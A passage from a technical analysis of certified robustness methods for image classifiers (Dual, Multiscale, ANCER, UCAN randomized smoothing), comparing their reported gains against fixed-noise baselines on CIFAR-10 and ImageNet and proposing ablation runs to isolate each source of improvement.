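| σ = 0.25 | no | 86.61 | 73.90 | 57.02 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| σ = 0.5 | no | 73.49 | 62.23 | 49.46 | 28.58 | 11.22 | 0 | 0 |
| σ = 1.0 | no | 47.98 | 39.85 | 32.17 | 19.34 | 10.30 | 4.89 | 2.15 |
| Fixed-noise envelope | no | 86.61 | 73.90 | 57.02 | 28.58 | 11.22 | 4.89 | 2.15 |
| Multiscale | yes | 76.51 | 54.78 | 39.15 | 21.33 | 11.40 | 5.31 | 2.34 |
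| Dual | no | 68.91 | 55.45 | 41.62 | 20.26 | 7.95 | 3.45 | 1.70 |
| Dual, 100-vote labels | yes | 70.53 | 57.48 | 45.27 | 24.68 | 12.46 | 6.65 | 3.14 |
| Dual, 10,000-vote labels | yes | 71.12 | 58.93 | 46.55 | 25.75 | 12.22 | 6.18 | 2.96 |

With fine-tuning, Dual beats Multiscale at every radius except 0. At radius 0.5 the lead is 6.1 or 7.4 points, depending on the version. However, Dual fine-tunes the classifier for the noise levels its estimator chooses, while Multiscale fine-tunes the denoiser.

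A rough comparison without fine-tuning is less favourable to Dual. The Multiscale paper reports 80.5%, 37.4%, 21.7% and 11.8% for its untuned cascade at radii 0, 0.5, 1.0 and 1.5. Dual is 4 points ahead at radius 0.5 but behind at the other three. The two papers use different image classifiers, and the one in Multiscale scores one to three points higher at most radii with ordinary smoothing. That difference is too small to explain the gap of almost 12 points at radius 0.

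On ImageNet at radius 0.5, Sun and colleagues report 60.6% for Dual in both versions of their paper, but its lead over Multiscale is 4.8 points in one and 16.6 in the other. For the smaller lead, they ran Multiscale with the same two noise levels as Dual, 0.5 and 1.0, and got 55.8%. For the larger, they quote 44.0% from the Multiscale paper, which used three noise levels and a different classifier.

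Most of the larger lead comes from the difference in classifiers. With ordinary smoothing at σ = 0.5, the Dual paper's classifier certifies 64.4% of images at radius 0.5 and the Multiscale paper's certifies 52.2%, a difference of 12.2 points.

Fixed noise is a much harder baseline to beat. On CIFAR-10, without fine-tuning, Dual is below the envelope at every radius. With fine-tuning, it is still below the envelope up to radius 1.25 but above it from 1.5. At radius 0.5, it scores 45.27%, compared with 57.02% for σ = 0.25 and 49.46% for σ = 0.5. At radius 2.0, it scores 6.65%, compared with 4.89% for σ = 1.0.

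Dual's lead at large radii may come entirely from fine-tuning, which the fixed-noise classifiers did not have. Fine-tuning raised Dual's result at radius 2.0 from 3.45% to 6.18%. In the Multiscale paper, fine-tuning the denoiser raised the result for fixed σ = 1.0 at the same radius from 6.4% to 8.8%. That 2.4-point gain is larger than Dual's lead over the untuned σ = 1.0 classifier in either version.

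On ImageNet, even the fine-tuned system stays below the envelope at every listed radius:

| Method | Fine-tuned? | R = 0 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| σ = 0.25 | no | 80.4 | 70.6 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| σ = 0.5 | no | 74.4 | 64.4 | 52.4 | 34.8 | 0 |
| σ = 1.0 | no | 56.0 | 47.8 | 37.4 | 29.4 | 24.0 |
| Dual | no | 67.8 | 54.6 | 40.4 | 28.0 | 15.6 |
| Dual | yes | 74.0 | 60.6 | 48.0 | 33.6 | 17.0 |

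The single classifier with σ = 0.5 is ahead of fine-tuned Dual at every radius up to 1.5, though the differences at 0 and 1.5 are small enough to be due to chance. It certifies nothing at radius 2.0 because 10,000 votes limit its certified radius to 1.60. With the usual 100,000 votes the limit would be 1.91, so the abrupt drop to zero depends partly on the sample budget.

### Which baseline answers which question

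The envelope combines results from different classifiers. On CIFAR-10, its 57.02% at radius 0.5 comes from σ = 0.25 and its 4.89% at radius 2.0 comes from σ = 1.0. Deploying the σ = 0.25 classifier gives no certificates at radius 2.0, while deploying the σ = 1.0 classifier gives only 32.17% at radius 0.5.

*Multi-scale Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* does not compare its cascade with the envelope because, it argues, the envelope assumes prior knowledge of the right noise level for each test image. The envelope assumes less than that. At any one radius, it uses the same noise level for all images, so a user only has to know which radius matters. Choosing the best level separately for each image would give a different, higher curve, which is the upper limit for any system that chooses from the same levels with the same classifier.

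Three baselines therefore answer different questions:

- The envelope suits a user who must withstand attacks up to a known radius and can choose the noise accordingly. For such a user, the published ImageNet results give no reason to prefer Dual.
- A single fixed-noise curve suits a user who needs one system for several radii. Against σ = 1.0 on CIFAR-10, fine-tuned Dual is better at every listed radius, though part of this gain comes from fine-tuning. Against σ = 0.5, it gives up a few points up to radius 1.25 in exchange for certificates beyond 1.60.
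- The best level for each image shows how much room for improvement remains. The gap between this curve and a sound system combines poor choices of noise with choices that the system cannot certify far enough.

A matched comparison for the user who needs one system is available in the tests of different noise levels by Sun and colleagues. They ran Dual with only σ = 0.25 and σ = 0.5, using the same denoiser and classifier as ordinary smoothing, both without fine-tuning:

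| Radius | Fixed σ = 0.5 | Dual, σ = 0.25 or 0.5 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 73.49 | 78.37 |
| 0.25 | 62.23 | 63.52 |
| 0.5 | 49.46 | 48.42 |
| 0.75 | 38.20 | 35.61 |
| 1.0 | 28.58 | 25.90 |
| 1.25 | 19.54 | 18.41 |
| 1.5 | 11.22 | 11.60 |

Per-input noise gains 4.9 points at radius 0 and 1.3 at radius 0.25, but loses 1.0 to 2.7 points at radii from 0.5 to 1.25. The 0.4-point gain at radius 1.5 is within sampling error. Restricting the system to two neighbouring noise levels instead of all three made it much better at small and medium radii, but it can no longer certify anything at radius 1.75 or above.

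## Separating the sources of a reported gain

In the two-level test of *Dual Randomized Smoothing*, the systems differ only in their choice of noise. ANCER's headline gain combines several changes. Unlike ordinary smoothing, ANCER chooses the noise for each image and gives every coordinate its own scale. Its score may also be the proxy radius (the radius of a ball with the same volume as the certified region). On CIFAR-10 with Gaussian training, the score rises from an ACR of 0.722 with fixed noise to an average proxy radius of 1.772, a gain of 145%. Eiras and colleagues also published two intermediate results, which divide this gain into three steps.

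### The three steps

- **Per-input choice.** The method of Alfarra and colleagues finds a noise level for each image. The certified region is still a ball.
- **Unequal scales.** ANCER starts from that level and adjusts the scale of each coordinate. The score is the enclosed radius of the resulting ellipsoid.
- **Change of measure.** The score becomes the proxy radius.

The next table lists the average after each step and the percentage of the total gain that each step contributes.

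| Data, norm, training | Fixed noise | Per-input level | Ellipsoid, enclosed | Ellipsoid, proxy | Choice | Scales | Measure |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2, Gaussian | 0.722 | 1.117 | 1.449 | 1.772 | 38% | 32% | 31% |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2, SmoothAdv | 0.834 | 1.011 | 1.224 | 1.573 | 24% | 29% | 47% |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2, MACER | 0.970 | 1.007 | 1.136 | 1.481 | 7% | 25% | 68% |
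| ImageNet, ℓ2, Gaussian | 1.098 | 1.234 | 1.810 | 1.981 | 15% | 65% | 19% |
| ImageNet, ℓ2, SmoothAdv | 1.287 | 1.428 | 1.807 | 1.965 | 21% | 56% | 23% |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ1 | 0.775 | 0.946 | 0.980 | 1.104 | 52% | 10% | 38% |
| ImageNet, ℓ1 | 0.683 | 0.729 | 0.730 | 1.513 | 6% | 0% | 94% |

In the last row, nearly all of the gain comes from the change of measure. Unequal scales raise the average enclosed radius by only 0.001 and change certified accuracy by at most two points at any listed radius, so the guarantee against an attacker with an ℓ1 budget is almost the same as before. The average proxy radius is 1.513, yet certified accuracy at an enclosed radius of 1.5 is 0%.

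For ℓ2 on ImageNet, most of ANCER's gain is in the enclosed radius. With Gaussian training, unequal scales raise certified accuracy at radius 1.5 from 36% to 61%. The change of measure therefore cannot account for ANCER's results in general.

The average enclosed radius can rise even when fewer images are certified at some radii. With MACER training on CIFAR-10, ANCER certifies 34%, 15% and 11% of images at radii 1.0, 1.5 and 2.0, compared with 37%, 24% and 14% for fixed noise, yet its ACR is 0.166 higher. If the published points are joined with straight lines, the area under the curve up to radius 2.5 is slightly smaller for ANCER than for fixed noise. By this estimate, the whole increase in ACR comes from radii above 2.5, which only about 9% of the images reach under either method.

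Large radii also contribute to the gain from the per-input step. With Gaussian training, radii above 2.5 account for about 0.18 of the 0.395 gain by the same calculation. Eiras and colleagues tried fixed noise levels only up to 1.0, and a higher one might have produced some of this gain.

Eiras and colleagues also counted the images on which ANCER's enclosed radius was at least as large as the radii from both simpler methods. On CIFAR-10, the share was 83% with Gaussian training, 73% with SmoothAdv and 50% with MACER. On ImageNet, it was 94% with Gaussian training and 90% with SmoothAdv. So for half of the CIFAR-10 images with MACER training, one of the simpler methods certified a ball that ANCER's ellipsoid did not contain.

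### Averages that no single classifier produced

Each average in the table combines several networks. For each kind of ℓ2 training, Eiras and colleagues used networks trained at four noise levels on CIFAR-10 and three on ImageNet. They describe the averages as "per radius across σ", which suggests that each one is the area under the fixed-noise envelope, the curve formed by using the best network at each radius.

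The published numbers seem too high for that. On ImageNet, Eiras and colleagues used the networks that Cohen and colleagues released, so the fixed-noise results should be nearly the same. The first row below gives the results of the best network at each radius, as *Towards Strong Certified Defense with Universal Asymmetric Randomization* lists them.

| Fixed noise, ImageNet | R = 0 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 2.5 | 3.0 |
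| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cohen and colleagues | 67 | 49 | 37 | 28 | 19 | 15 | 12 |
| Eiras and colleagues | 70 | 56 | 41 | 31 | 19 | 14 | 12 |

At radii of 2.0 and above, only the σ = 1.0 network can certify anything, and the rows agree to within a point. At smaller radii, where two or three networks can certify images, the second row is 3 to 7 points higher. Eiras and colleagues would get this pattern if they gave each image the largest radius that any of the networks produced. This explanation is an inference, because their paper does not describe such a step and different test images could account for part of the gap.

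If it is right, the fixed-noise baseline already includes a choice of network for every image, so the first step would measure only what a finer choice adds.

On either reading, 0.722 is not any single classifier's average. Combining networks also complicates the last step, because the network with the largest enclosed radius may not have the largest proxy radius. The two averages can then come from different ellipsoids.

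An appendix gives the cleanest breakdown available, but only for one CIFAR-10 network, trained with SmoothAdv at σ = 1.0. Its averages are 0.565, 0.694, 0.871 and 0.992, and the three steps contribute 30%, 41% and 28% of the gain. The change of measure adds 14% to the enclosed radius, compared with 29% in the combined SmoothAdv results.

### Why the shares depend on the order

The share of the gain attributed to each of the three changes depends on the order in which they are made. For a ball, the proxy radius equals the ordinary radius, so changing the measure before the shape adds nothing. On ImageNet with ℓ1, that order would attribute 94% of the gain to unequal scales and none to the measure. Both orders give arithmetically correct attributions, but the gain requires both an ellipsoid-like region and a score based on volume.

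The choice of noise and the shape interact. For the SmoothAdv network at σ = 1.0, Eiras and colleagues averaged the noise scales that ANCER had found for all the images and applied the resulting pattern to every image. The ACR was 0.329 by enclosed radius and 0.379 by proxy radius, both well below the 0.565 for ordinary fixed noise.

With this result, we have the average for every combination of the three changes. The next table shows how much each change adds when we apply them in different orders.

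| Order of the changes | Per-input choice | Unequal scales | Proxy radius |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Choice, scales, measure | +0.129 | +0.177 | +0.121 |
| Choice, measure, scales | +0.129 | +0.298 | 0 |
| Scales, choice, measure | +0.542 | −0.236 | +0.121 |
| Scales, measure, choice | +0.613 | −0.236 | +0.050 |
| Mean of all six orders | +0.359 | +0.019 | +0.049 |

Every row adds up to 0.427. In the published order, unequal scales appear to contribute the most, but on average over all orders, per-input choice accounts for 84% of the gain and unequal scales for only 4%.

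The mean depends on a weak version of fixed unequal noise, so it is not the true answer either. Nobody had trained the network for the averaged pattern or optimised the pattern for all images. Accuracy at radius 0 fell from 45% to 29%, which suggests the noise was too strong for the network. A better pattern would make unequal scales alone look more useful.

### How an ellipsoid can contain a larger ball

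The enclosed radius is the smallest scale multiplied by r = Φ⁻¹(p_A), so unequal scales can increase it by raising either factor.

Eiras and colleagues tested whether ANCER's gain came only from its longer search. On one CIFAR-10 network, they ran the per-input search with equal scales for 100 extra steps, to match ANCER's total. The resulting noise levels were distributed similarly to ANCER's smallest scales, but ANCER's values of r were much larger, so its gain came mainly from more agreement among the votes. Eiras and colleagues conclude that the unequal noise is better aligned with the decision boundaries.

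Higher agreement is still surprising, because ANCER never reduces a scale below its starting level σ. Its noise is therefore equivalent to ordinary noise of level σ plus extra independent noise. The vote share under this noise is the ordinary vote share averaged over randomly shifted copies of the image, so agreement can rise only if the winning class has a higher average share at those copies than at the original image.

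A two-dimensional example shows how this can happen. Suppose the input is the origin, and f returns class A everywhere except where the first coordinate exceeds 1 or the second lies between −0.3 and 0.3. With σ = 1 in both directions, A gets 64% of the votes and the radius is 0.37. Raising σ to 10 in only the second direction moves most noisy copies out of the narrow strip, so A gets 82% and the enclosed radius is 0.92. Raising σ in both directions also moves many copies past the boundary at 1, so no single noise level gives a radius above 0.7.

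A less favourable explanation for the gain on real networks is that ANCER's search may find noise textures that the network associates with the class it already predicts, rather than directions in which the image is safe. The search changes thousands of scales in whatever direction makes the network more confident in that class. An ImageNet input has 49 times as many scales to adjust as a CIFAR-10 input, and unequal scales contribute more to the ℓ2 gain on ImageNet. This is consistent with the explanation but does not establish it.

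The distinction matters if an attacker's image arrives before the original, because the search would then favour whichever class leads at the altered image. One could test this by running the search on adversarial images and checking how often it strengthens the wrong class.

### Unequal noise that is the same for every image

A fairer test of unequal scales would train the network with the noise and use the same pattern of scales for all inputs. UCAN includes two versions that do this, and both are sound.

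The pattern-wise version sets the scale at image position (a, b), measured from the image centre, to κ‖(a, b)‖² + ι, where κ controls how quickly the scale increases towards the border and ι is the scale at the centre. The dataset-wise version learns the scales with a small network that receives a constant input, so its output cannot depend on the image. The network trains together with the classifier, using a loss that rewards either the mean scale or the smallest one.

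The comparison with ordinary noise of σ = 1 appears as curves without a table, but the UCAN paper describes the results:

| Noise | Certified accuracy by enclosed radius | Certified accuracy by proxy radius |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pattern-wise | slight gain, but a loss on CIFAR-10 | better |
| Dataset-wise | modest gain | large gain |

These descriptions come from the MNIST and CIFAR-10 experiments. On ImageNet, the paper reports moderate gains by proxy radius for both versions.

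Most of the contrast comes from the geometry. For the pattern with κ = ι = 1, the Euclidean norm, and coordinates from −1 to 1 across the image, rescaling to a mean of 1 gives a smallest scale of 0.6 and a geometric mean of about 0.97. If p_A stays the same, the enclosed radius falls by 40% and the proxy radius by 3%. To keep an enclosed radius of 1.0, p_A would have to rise from 0.84 to 0.95, but keeping the same proxy radius would only require a rise to 0.85.

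The dataset-wise version doesn't isolate unequal scales completely. It also learns a fixed shift for every pixel. In addition, the UCAN paper tuned the limit on the noise scales for each dataset while holding the baseline at σ = 1. On MNIST, its proxy radius reaches 6. With 100,000 votes, that requires a geometric mean scale of at least 1.57, so the noise was considerably stronger than the baseline's. Ordinary noise at σ = 1.57 would also have allowed radii up to 6. (The paper later describes this result as an improvement of "up to 6x", but 6 is the radius itself, and the baseline could already reach 3.81.)

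Even with these advantages, the enclosed radius improved little. ANCER's averaged pattern did worse, but the network had not been trained for it. The two controls suggest that fixed unequal scales do little to improve an ℓ2 guarantee, and that ANCER's gain in enclosed radius depends on matching the scales to each image.

### Queries and running time

For each image, Eiras and colleagues run 100 optimisation steps with 100 noisy copies per step. This adds 10,000 queries to the search for the starting level and the 100,100 queries of the standard certificate. Each optimisation query also needs a gradient, so it takes more compute than a vote. The final certificate uses fresh votes.

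The average certification times, in seconds per image on one graphics card, were:

| Network and dataset | Fixed noise | Per-input level | ANCER |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 1.6 | 1.8 | 2.7 |
| WideResNet-40, CIFAR-10 | 7.4 | 9.5 | 11.5 |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 109.5 | 136.0 | 147.0 |

ANCER takes 34% to 69% longer than fixed noise. The extra computation cannot explain its gain, because 69% more votes would raise the maximum radius under fixed noise by only about 3%.

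The added computation is greater when the classifier is in use. Eiras and colleagues note that, because of the memory, making a prediction takes as long as computing a certificate. An ordinary smoothed classifier can make a prediction from far fewer votes, without computing a radius each time. On ImageNet, ANCER would need about two and a half minutes to classify each image.

### Runs that would isolate each source

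Changing several things at once can also distort comparisons between different kinds of certificate. Eiras and colleagues compare ANCER's 77% certified accuracy at radius 0.5 on CIFAR-10 with less than 60% for the gradient-based certificate in *Higher-Order Certification for Randomized Smoothing*. Only ANCER changes the noise for each image, so the difference is weak evidence of which bound is tighter.

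Changes in training can also contribute to a reported gain. Alfarra and colleagues report improvements of 9% on CIFAR-10 and 6% on ImageNet at radius 0.5 after using per-input noise in both training and certification. Those figures alone do not show how much of the improvement comes from certification.

Six runs would separate the sources in a method like ANCER:

- **Run A:** the baseline network, fixed equal noise and the usual number of votes.
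- **Run B:** the same as A, with as many queries as the new method uses in total.
- **Run C:** the same as B, with the new method's network.
- **Run D:** the same network as C, with one unequal noise pattern for all images.
- **Run E:** the same network as C, with a sound per-input choice among equal noise levels.
- **Run F:** the same network as C, with a sound per-input choice of unequal scales.

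Runs D to F use the same total number of queries as run C, including any used for search. All scores are enclosed radii unless marked otherwise in the table.

| Source of the gain | Comparison | Held fixed | Varies |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Votes | A and B | network, noise, bound | number of queries |
| Training | B and C | noise, queries, bound | network |
| Unequal scales alone | C and D | network, queries, same noise for all images | equal or unequal scales |
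| Per-input choice alone | C and E | network, queries, equal scales | fixed or per-input noise |
| Unequal scales, given per-input choice | E and F | network, queries, per-input choice | equal or unequal scales |
| Per-input choice, given unequal scales | D and F | network, queries, unequal scales | fixed or per-input noise |
| Measure | F, scored twice | every ellipsoid | enclosed or proxy radius |
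| Soundness | F, before and after the step that makes it sound | network, noise, votes | the guarantee |

The last two rows need no extra run. But if the soundness step is a memory, the test must include altered images that arrive before their originals.

Runs A to C should cover fixed noise levels as high as those the per-input search can reach, with one level chosen on separate images and used for the whole test set. The overall noise level in run D should be equally adjustable. Otherwise, the effect of stronger noise could be mistaken for a benefit of per-input choice or unequal scales.

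The choice of network also affects the result. Training on equal noise alone disadvantages D and F, while training on ANCER's noise disadvantages C. Training on a mixture of the noise types would be a reasonable compromise. Results from networks trained separately for each noise type are also useful, but they are a comparison of complete systems, because the network changes along with the noise.

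ANCER's results for the SmoothAdv network at σ = 1.0 come closest to this design. They include versions of A, D, E and F on the same network, though with unequal numbers of queries and an unoptimised pattern for D. A properly trained D and a wider range of fixed noise levels would be the most useful additions.
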